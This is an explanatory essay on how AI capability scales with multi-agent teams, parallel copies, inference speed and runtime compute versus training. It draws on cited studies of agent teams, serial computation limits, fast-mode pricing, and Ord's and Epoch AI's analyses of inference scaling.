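The financial questions can be divided into separate parts. One agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned separate members to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting was needed.

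Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the benchmarks, but this average mostly reflects the choice of benchmarks. The small differences in the table may also be due to chance, especially for command-line tasks and software repairs, where each combination had only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable finding: teams help less once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this, but with only six benchmarks it is hard to separate this effect from that of divisibility. A high starting score also leaves less room for improvement.

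Because the budgets were equal, the study is a good guide for someone dividing a fixed supply of computation, but not for someone who can give every new copy a full budget of its own. Runs averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning, which a team had to share, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed single runs of millions of tokens. The Minecraft teams may have failed partly because they used up their tokens on messages.

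The teams whose members worked separately did worst on the Minecraft tasks, at 17.0%. Their software had no voting or checking step, so this result doesn't contradict the gains Brown and colleagues found with a checker.

### The best size for a team

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did best with fewer when the members debated as equals. Six agents take nearly three times as many turns as three, according to a formula the researchers estimated from their measurements. The formula is based on small teams, so we can't infer much from it about thousands of copies.

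In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents, all using the model Kimi K2, build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimal size. But total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. Tokens per agent naturally fall at first when more agents share a job, and this measure doesn't show whether eight agents built better applications or finished sooner.

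In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, a lead agent sends others to search in parallel. The system uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to Anthropic's 2025 account, which Kim and colleagues cite. That figure includes the extra tokens that research would take even with a single agent.

### When a fresh copy helps

If one agent could use everything in its context perfectly, splitting a fixed reasoning budget among several agents would help little, because every message between them leaves something out. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this for questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team, unless the experimenters made the single agent's context hard enough to use.

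Long jobs can create this difficulty by themselves. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. As its context grows with each transaction, it makes more mistakes. A fresh copy makes fewer, but has only the information in the previous copy's summary. In the paper's illustrative figures, a single agent's error rate rises from about 1% per step to 19% by the hundredth step, and each handover has about a 2% chance of losing something essential.

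With these figures, a single agent completes a 20-step ledger without error 57% of the time, while copies that each do five steps succeed 71% of the time. For 100 steps, the single agent succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts, while the copies succeed 16% of the time.

Anchan and Sen then measured one model's error rates on one such task and predicted that splitting the work would help beyond about ten steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of their predictions. They did not test the shorter ledgers on which they expected the single agent to do better.

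These copies work one after another, so they save no time. Their advantage comes from the fresh context, and a single agent would get much the same benefit if it summarised its work and cleared its context every five steps.

How the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which an expert's way of splitting up a task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams failed. The best approach can depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of writing programs with proofs that they work, splitting the job into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 but made GPT-5 and two Claude models do worse than when they worked step by step.

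### One system or a hundred?

We usually count people by counting bodies, but this doesn't work for copies of a model. *The Pando Problem* (2025), by AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, is named after a grove of aspens in Utah that could be called one tree or many, because its tens of thousands of trunks grow from a single root system. Kulveit argues that claims about what "the AI" wants are similarly unclear, because "the AI" could mean the weights, one running conversation, or a character that appears in many conversations.

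Sharing the same weights isn't enough to make copies one system in any useful sense, since two instances of the same model can negotiate against each other for different clients. Models with different weights can also act as one system. The hint writer that Labiad and colleagues trained also helped Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from another company, and together they solved problems that Llama had missed.

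A shared goal seems more important, but copies with no conflicts of interest may still need to find out what the others know. Bostrom expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid much of the friction of human organisations. The teams that Kim and colleagues studied had common goals, and most used a single model throughout, but those whose members communicated took 26 to 44 turns on average, compared with 7 for one agent.

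Each copy has a separate memory. An instance's memory is text, so software can copy it perfectly, but another instance can use it only if it fits in that instance's context. If 100 instances have each written 50,000 tokens, their combined memory is 5 million tokens, 25 times the size of a 200,000-token context. So they have to send each other summaries, which leave things out. A billion copies that pool their memories every hour, as Bostrom imagines, would need some other way to combine what they have learned.

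When measuring capability, it makes sense to treat copies as one system if their organisation affects the result. With the same total computation, one agent answered 34.9% of the finance questions and a coordinated team answered 63.1%, and an evaluator could not have calculated the team's score from the single agent's. If a hundred copies attempt a problem separately, they don't need to be treated as one system, because an evaluator who knows one copy's success rate on each problem can calculate how often at least one will succeed.

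## What does faster thinking add, and what does it cost?

Running more copies helps little with work in which each step depends on the one before. To finish such work sooner, an operator has to run a single copy faster, and AI companies now sell this as a separate service. Anthropic's *Fast mode* produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at a higher price. It uses the same model, and the company promises "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

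In the simplest case, a faster instance takes the same steps in less time and gives the same answer earlier. An answer of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes at 50 tokens per second and four minutes at 125. The extra speed adds something only if those six minutes matter, which they don't to someone who reads the answer the next morning.

### When earlier means more

Suppose an intruder is copying a hospital's records and will finish in five minutes, and a model needs 30,000 tokens to work out which account to block. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes ten minutes, which is too late. With the same weights but at 125 tokens per second, it takes four minutes, which leaves a minute to block the account before the copying finishes.

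In a timed game, the value of speed depends partly on the opponent's hardware. If two instances of one model have ten minutes each for all their moves, the one running at 125 tokens per second can use 75,000 tokens, while the one running at 50 can use only 30,000. The faster one will probably win, provided that extra thinking still improves its play. If both become ten times as fast, they may both play better, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

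Among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and running time in Epoch AI's data, halving the error rate typically means running roughly two to six times slower. An operator with a fixed deadline and a 2.5-fold speed-up could therefore switch to a slower, more accurate model and cut errors by roughly 30% to 60%. An error rate of 20% would fall to between 8% and 14%. Much of that improvement would come from the better model's weights, but without the extra speed that model would miss the deadline.

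Other work has no deadline but goes out of date. A project that needs 1.5 billion tokens in strict order takes 347 days at 50 tokens per second, 139 days at 125 and 35 days at 500. If a model 2.5 times as fast comes out in six months, waiting for it will finish the project almost four weeks sooner than starting now at 50 tokens per second. The slow run may also outlast the service it uses. Anthropic withdrew fast mode for Claude Opus 4.7 29 days after declaring it obsolete, according to the *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

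The same guide recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that a model does on its own. That is sensible when nobody is waiting for the result, but speed can also matter most for a long task.

### Which work is serial?

It isn't always obvious whether steps have to come in order. A million numbers can be added in parallel, even though a person with a calculator needs the running total before adding the next number. Half a million copies could add one pair each, a quarter of a million could then add pairs of the results, and so on. They would have the total after 20 rounds, while a single copy would need 999,999 additions.

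Rule 110, a procedure that mathematicians study, seems to have no such trick. It starts with a row of cells, each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's state in the next row from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Copies of an AI system can divide up the cells within a row, but they must finish that row before starting the next, and nobody knows a general way to skip far ahead.

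*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition from computer science to separate parallel problems from inherently serial ones. A problem is parallel if a network of simple components can solve it within two limits. As the input size *N* grows, the number of components may grow no faster than a fixed power of *N*, such as *N*². The network's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of components that must act one after another, may grow no faster than a fixed power of log *N*, where log *N* is about 20 when *N* is a million. All other problems are inherently serial.

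Addition is parallel by this definition. Rule 110 is inherently serial if at least one problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable total number of steps is not parallel. Almost all experts believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that many problems that matter for AI are inherently serial, including physical simulation, long series of decisions and mathematical questions. Their argument about physics uses a 1982 design for a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another. If someone could always predict where the balls end up without following each collision, they could skip ahead in any computation the balls perform. Their case for mathematics is less direct, and the claim that more parallel computing won't be enough there remains a hypothesis.

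Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard one, but on their account extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The illustration is imperfect, because nine copies could speed up the hard puzzle too, by each trying a different digit in the same blank. Liu and colleagues accept that for some very hard problems, which may need an exponential amount of searching, the total computation matters more than its order.

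They also accept that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most of the examples people meet are not, and that a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer. The definition itself rules out shrinking the time to a power of log *N*, but it leaves open whether a hundred copies could finish ten times as fast as one. "Copies cannot replace speed" is therefore strictly true only of the part of a job that nobody can divide, and we can't work out from the theory how large that part is in a real project.

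### What longer chains of thought can compute

Language models also have a limit on serial computation. They produce each token by passing the context through a fixed number of layers (80 in Llama 2 70B), however hard the question is. They get around this limit by writing out their working in a chain of thought. Each new token joins the context, so the next pass through the layers can build on the last one.

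Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this can add for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their answer depends on how the amount of working grows with the length of the input, *n*:

| Tokens of working | What an ideal transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a network of fixed depth can solve |
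| About log *n* | Little more; it still can't always tell whether a map of one-way streets has a route from A to B |
| About *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as which of five cups hides a ball after *n* swaps |
| About *n*² | Find out whether the map has a route |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of *n* |

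The main result behind the table is that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* tokens of working. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that uses *t* tokens of working in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *n* is the input length. A longer chain of working can therefore let a model solve problems that it could not solve with a shorter one, without any change to its weights.

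The positive results are about an idealised transformer. Its attention gives each earlier token either no weight or the same weight as the other tokens selected. It also has a slightly altered version of a standard component that rescales numbers between layers, and the precision of its arithmetic grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable parameters exist for this design, but not that training would find them.

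The negative results hold for any weights, but they depend on conjectures like the one about Rule 110. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't determine the input length at which a particular model will fail.

Later work broadly agrees. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (short title), a 2026 paper on their logic, cites a similar result by Li and colleagues for networks with fixed precision. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought in the narrow class at the top of the table. Researchers have also begun to calculate the shortest chain of thought that particular problems require.

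All of these results are about the length of the chain rather than how fast a model writes it. If a problem needs at least *T* tokens in order and an instance writes *v* tokens per second, the shortest possible time is

*T* ÷ *v*.

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. Without a deadline, a slow instance with a large enough token budget can solve everything a fast one can.

### Waiting for experiments and people

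A faster model still has to wait for everything outside it. Suppose a task takes ten days, of which two go on waiting for experiments to finish or people to reply:

| Speed of thinking | Time thinking | Time waiting | Total | Whole task speeds up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | – |
| 2.5 times | 3.2 days | 2 days | 5.2 days | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 2 days | 2.8 days | 3.6 times |
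| 100 times | 2 hours | 2 days | 2.1 days | 4.8 times |

Amdahl's law applies to speed as it does to copies. Waiting takes up 20% of the task's time at ordinary speed, so the whole task gets less than five times faster, however fast the system thinks. At 100 times the ordinary thinking speed, the system spends 96% of its time waiting.

The table assumes the waiting time stays fixed, but a fast thinker may be able to shorten it. During a two-day wait, a system running at 100 times the ordinary speed can do 200 days of thinking. It could plan for every likely result, or replace three experiments with one that answers the same questions. But it can't make cells in a dish divide faster, and some facts can be learned only by measurement.

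Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects this kind of gap in science. It forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of research and development will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts, which would give people strong reasons to speed up the physical parts.

Digital work also involves waiting. A programming agent waits for software to build, for tests to run and for somebody to approve its changes. Anthropic says fast mode increases the model's output tokens per second rather than shortening the wait for the first token.

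### Why fast tokens cost more

As we saw, speed and copies compete for the same chips, and batching lets one reading of the weights serve many instances. Erdil gives the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic:

*b* = *pC* ÷ 2*B*.

Here *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *C* is the chip's arithmetic operations per second and *B* is the number of bytes it can read per second. For an Nvidia H100 chip and two-byte weights, *b* is about 300 instances under ideal conditions. Up to that number, the instances share each read of the weights, so adding more barely slows the others. Beyond it, the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity, so adding instances slows all of them and makes tokens no cheaper.

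To run a model faster than one chip can read its weights, an operator splits them among several chips that read in parallel. The chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer. Each exchange has a delay of about 7 microseconds, however little data it carries. For a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to more than 2 milliseconds per token. More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the exchanges, so beyond a certain number they make the model slower. Erdil calculates that without these delays, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed each time the cost per token doubled.

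In his figures for Llama 3 70B, the price rises steeply near the maximum speed. At 107 tokens per second, seven H100s can run 136 instances together, and a million tokens cost $0.27. The highest speed he finds is 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips running a single instance. At his price of $2 per chip per hour, a million tokens then cost about $70, which is some 260 times as much for less than twice the speed. Few operators would run only one instance this way, since adding several more would slow it very little.

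At more ordinary speeds, measurements show that price rises less steeply with speed. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the hardware cost the same per hour throughout, total output rose 2.6-fold while the number of requests rose sixfold, so each request ran at about 43% of its former speed. Going from 48 requests back to 8 would therefore give customers 2.3 times the speed for 2.6 times the price per token.

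AI companies charge similar premiums. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports the prices for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's prices for a later model. The other prices are from OpenAI's *Fast mode* and *GPT-6 Astra*. LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's speed increase.

| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price increase | Speed increase |
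|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 times | about 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price) | $20 | $40 | 2 times | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 times | up to 2.5 times |

Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so Anthropic's cut from six times the standard price to twice may not mean that the cost of providing speed fell by two-thirds. OpenAI also sells Astra's output for $25 per million tokens to customers who can wait. The same output from the same weights therefore costs $25, $50 or $100 per million tokens, depending on how soon the customer wants it.

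If we assume that Astra's standard speed is 50 tokens per second, an hour of output from one instance costs $9, or $45 in fast mode. For the same $45, a customer could run five standard instances for an hour and get 900,000 tokens, twice the fast instance's 450,000. The five would be better for checking contracts. For a proof that needs 450,000 tokens generated in order, the fast instance takes an hour, while a standard one takes two and a half hours and costs half as much.

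Speculative decoding increases speed at little or no extra cost. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the guesses supply the tokens it would otherwise have to generate one at a time. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, under a rule that leaves every possible text as probable as if the large model had generated it alone. Erdil calculates that this would roughly double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B if it accepted 80% of the guesses.

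Better hardware has so far increased the number of copies that can be run more than the speed of each copy. Erdil compares three generations of Nvidia chips and finds that each one raises speed by about 25% at a given cost per token and halves the number of chips needed. Larger models are also slower. By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights runs at a tenth of the speed.

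Specialised chips can go well beyond these limits. Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) claims more than 1,200 tokens per second for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, though Cerebras makes the hardware and has a commercial interest in the claim.

### One cluster at two speeds

Suppose a company trains a model on a cluster that performs 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and then uses the whole cluster to run it. The model uses a trillion weights for each token, so each token takes about 2 trillion operations. The cluster performs

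5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

which is enough for about 29 million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, it could run about 580,000 instances.

That figure does not account for lost efficiency. Erdil estimates that at practical speeds, chips do only a third to a fifth as much useful arithmetic when writing tokens as when reading a prompt. If training used the chips about as efficiently as reading does, the cluster could run between 115,000 and 190,000 instances.

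At 500 tokens per second, there could be at most a tenth as many instances, or 58,000 before losses. The losses would be larger, because fast instances need smaller batches. H100s probably couldn't run any instances at that speed. The highest speed Erdil calculates for GPT-4, based on an outside account of its design, is 106 tokens per second using 460 chips. To reach 500 tokens per second, a company running a model with a trillion active weights would need different hardware or a smaller model.

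A company might not want to run millions of copies of a model on the cluster that trained it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a company would do this with a digital researcher. If the company wants those copies to develop a better model, it will also need chips for their experiments and for the next training run.

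Estimates of AI labour often combine speed and copies into one number. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) divides the tokens that a company's models process in a day by the number a human worker processes in reading, thinking and writing. Its main text puts the result at about 7 million workers, for the tasks that AI can already do. By this method, 580,000 instances running at 50 tokens per second count as the same number of workers as 58,000 running at 500. But if a project needs 43 million tokens generated one after another, the slower instances take ten days and the faster ones take one.

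## Can runtime compute take the place of a better model?

The company with the cluster could spend another 100 days training a better model instead of running the one it has. Both uses of the chips can lead to the same result, because a weaker model that thinks for longer can sometimes match a stronger one that answers quickly. In those cases, whether an improvement counts as a resource or a capability depends partly on whether the computation happens during training or at runtime.

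### Exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early measurement of the trade-off between training and runtime compute. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Before each move, a program uses the network to search through possible moves and replies. An operator can enlarge this search without changing the weights, and Jones varied it from 1 position to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute made up for a search about 15 times smaller. If that rate holds across the range, 100 times the training compute replaces about 225 times the runtime compute.

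These rates compare multiples of training and runtime compute, but the absolute amounts are very unequal. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that a single pass through a model, which produces one token in a language model, takes about the square root of the number of operations used in training. If training took 10²⁴ operations, a pass takes about 10¹². Using 15 times as much compute for the pass adds about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, while ten times the training adds 9 × 10²⁴. Jones's explanation for the difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

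Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex analysis and found that the exchange rate between training and runtime compute changes with the level of play. For weak players, ten times the training was worth about 40 times the runtime compute. For strong players, 40 times the training was worth only about 13 times the runtime compute. At perfect play, neither could replace the other, because a player needed a certain amount of both.

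They also estimated what extra runtime compute could do for language models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Increase in runtime compute | Increase in training it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap attempts, such as code and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

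Developers can also use more computation in training to reduce the amount needed at runtime. Training on more text adds no weights, so a developer can keep training a small model until it matches a larger one, and the small model takes less computation to produce each token. Companies with many customers have good reason to do this. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected them to sell models that are cheap to run, while using more runtime compute to get better results internally or for a few customers.

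Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether extra runtime compute could replace a larger model on 500 competition maths questions. They compared one of Google's PaLM 2 models with a model about 14 times as large, and gave the smaller model enough extra runtime compute to make the total compute for training and use equal. The smaller model used the extra compute to revise its answers, or to search through partial solutions while another model scored each step. It often did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, but the extra compute helped very little on the hardest ones.

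How much extra the smaller model gets depends on how heavily people will use it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running takes about two. If both models train on *X* tokens and the larger one then writes *Y* tokens for its users, the smaller one can write *k* times as many for the same total cost, where

6*X* + 2*kY* = 14 × (6*X* + 2*Y*), so *k* = 14 + 39*X*/*Y*.

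If users need only a tenth as many tokens as training used, the smaller model can think for about 400 times as long per question. If they need ten times as many, it can think for only about 18 times as long. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that, for harder questions, a larger model was the better use of compute if people were going to use it heavily.

This comparison leaves out the 2,048 attempts per question that the team used to sort questions by difficulty. It also leaves out the smaller model's special training. The model needed that training before it could usefully revise or check its work, so its gains did not come from runtime compute alone.

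Later work found that runtime compute could make up for a much larger gap in model size on some tasks. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of maths problems. But the smaller model had help from a scoring model, and the best way to use the extra compute varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Competition maths also suits this approach. Snell and colleagues chose it because they expected runtime compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to reason from it.

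The newest estimate is close to the oldest. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, almost the same as in Hex.

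Smaller models also use less computation per token. If the models with more training had about three times as many weights, as the standard recipe for scaling up implies, a smaller model generating 14 times the tokens would use less than five times the computation. The comparison is still rough because the models also differ in age and design.

### Schooling and time on the job

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord likened training to sending an employee through school and university, and runtime compute to giving the employee longer to do the job. Someone who has to dictate a client's report in ten minutes will produce a worse one than someone who has 100 or 1,000 minutes to draft and revise it.

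A developer pays for training once but for runtime compute on every answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, gives rough figures for a model with a trillion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. After 10 billion answers, it has written as many tokens as it was trained on. If each answer is 100 times as long, this takes 100 million answers. But if the model answers only one question, it can write trillions of tokens before the developer's total bill changes noticeably.

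Longer answers also leave fewer chips for other work. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a company that multiplies the runtime compute per task by 100 can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. A company that gets the same improvement from training avoids most of this loss, though a larger model needs more compute to run.

An employee who spends 1,000 minutes on a report will probably write the next one faster, but a model retains nothing from the work once its context is gone, unless somebody trains it on what it wrote. Ord therefore distinguishes runtime compute used in deployment to answer customers from runtime compute used during training to produce examples for a model to learn from.

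### Turning runtime compute into weights

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how the second use works. Jones's Hex players came from AlphaZero, a closely related method. Ord describes these steps:

1. Start with a network that looks at a board and estimates which moves are good and who will win. AlphaGo Zero's first network was random.
2. Let a search program consult the network thousands of times before each move. The combination plays better than the network alone, but costs far more.
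3. Have the combination play 25,000 games against itself.
4. Train the network to predict immediately which moves the long search chose and who won.
5. Repeat with the improved network.

Each round turns some of the benefit of searching into better first impressions, which improve the next search. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, further training no longer helped. Differences in Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. With search, the program was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

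Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. It had learned entirely from games that used search, so its weights already reflected the runtime compute spent on those games. Searching during play added another 2,130 points. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

A developer could try the same with a language model. Suppose a model solves a kind of maths problem once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $1, and a program checks the answers. A solution then costs about $1,000. The developer spends $10 million on solutions to 10,000 of these problems and trains the model on those solutions. If the retrained model solves similar problems once in ten attempts, a customer can get a solution for about $10.

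Someone who regards the original thousand attempts as a resource would have to say that the developer has turned a resource into a capability. But if the model can only repeat the 10,000 solutions, training has stored results, as a library would. If it also solves new problems of the same kind, it has learned something more general. An evaluator can tell which by testing it on problems that were not in its training data.

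Reasoning models already learn partly this way. Developers have them write long chains of reasoning about problems with known answers, and reward the chains that reach the right answer. This teaches a model to use a long chain well. The more ambitious plan is to train the model to give the same answer without the chain, then have the improved model reason at length again, and repeat this for many rounds.

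In the interview, Ord gave AlphaGo Zero's exact process a below 50% chance of working for language models, perhaps 10%, but he thought something similar had a substantial chance. One obstacle is that many tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. For example, a company can't send a regulator 10,000 versions of an email to find out which one is persuasive. In October 2025, Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with this method on language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a success in public data either, but noted that cheaper runtime compute makes the method easier to try.

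### How much of the recent progress was runtime compute?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with a late version of Sonnet 3.5. He assumed Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning to estimate its score if it wrote as little as the older model. He credited the difference between the models' scores at that length to training, and the rest of the improvement to the extra tokens.

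| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training. They switched off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning and compared it with the older model, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method corrects for this difference.

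However, his percentages depend on adding the effect of training first and the effect of length second. Reversing the order would require the older model's score when writing 30 times as much, which his charts don't include. Ord himself says that models become incoherent over longer stretches unless developers train them not to. If the older model would have gained nothing from the extra length, all 34 points on MATH level 5 could equally be attributed to training. The evidence is stronger for his point about cost, that users have to pay for about 30 times as many tokens to get the full improvement.

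Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines what further training could add, focusing on reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards correct answers. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times the runtime compute raised the score on a maths test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that companies will soon be unable to afford much more progress from reinforcement learning. They would then depend on runtime compute, which he regards as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

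One step in his argument looks too pessimistic. He cites Jones for the claim that 100 times the training compute is worth roughly 1,000 times the runtime compute, and infers that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. But Jones's own rate gives 225 times, not 1,000, so by the same reasoning reinforcement learning would have to grow about 50,000-fold, which would still be extremely expensive.

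Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's argument, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that somebody has to pay for those outputs every time. It disputes his 10,000-fold figure because he had few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, although Ord found a version that showed the relative scale. The reply also points to a different training algorithm with more than twice the slope of a common one, though that comparison used far less computation than o1 did.

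The larger disagreement is about how long the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year.

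Ord's charts mostly follow the best models at the time of their release, while Epoch AI follows the price of reaching a fixed score. Both can be right, because each new result may be expensive at first and cheap two years later, when the newest models are doing something else that is expensive.

Part of the rise in cost may also come from giving models bigger jobs, which need more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore counts an improvement as runtime scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost. For the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time, it estimates that a model costs roughly 3% as much as a person, and finds that this share has not risen as models have improved. This is a good reason not to read rising bills as a sign of worsening efficiency, but it doesn't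 affect the Sonnet comparison, in which the questions stayed the same while the number of tokens rose.

### What the same result costs a year later

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 now would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two. Other estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running one collection of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year, but the average is 27-fold or 32,000-fold depending on whether it includes a single outlying series.

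An operator who keeps the old weights gets only part of this saving. Cheaper chips and better software for running models help old and new models alike. Other savings require new weights, such as those from training a small model to imitate a large model's reasoning, or training a model to reason more concisely. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, a different model reached the same score with about a ninth of the tokens, because training had replaced computation that the earlier model needed at runtime.

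Falling prices also mean that an expensive run today can show what ordinary runs will be able to do later. A system that costs $10,000 an hour today will cost $10 an hour in three years if prices fall tenfold a year, or $80 if they fall fivefold a year. Ord expects such a system to spread gradually as it becomes affordable to more users, whereas a system that was cheap from the start could spread as soon as its developer released it.

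Nobody knows how long the fall will continue. Ord expects it to stop, possibly while some systems are still too expensive for almost every task. Epoch AI suggests that models below a certain size may never be good general agents. It also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use, so the real fall may be slower than the measured one. Elsewhere, Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips could even raise the price of the newest models for a time.

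### Where a weaker model stops improving

Runtime compute can be traded for a better model only where the weaker model can reach the same result. Each of Jones's networks improved with more search, then levelled off. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern for language models. Their scores seem to rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of runtime compute, but over a wide enough range the line becomes an S-curve. We saw the flat part of such a curve when older models stopped improving on FrontierMath.

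Epoch AI estimates that runtime compute can often substitute for training over a range of a few orders of magnitude. Combining techniques extends this range, but by less than one might hope, because they often help in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combinations could match the effect of perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much training. Better methods and training a model to reason for longer can both raise the limit. Ruiloba Portilla finds that on some benchmarks the number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has grown over time, but scores still levelled off in every period.

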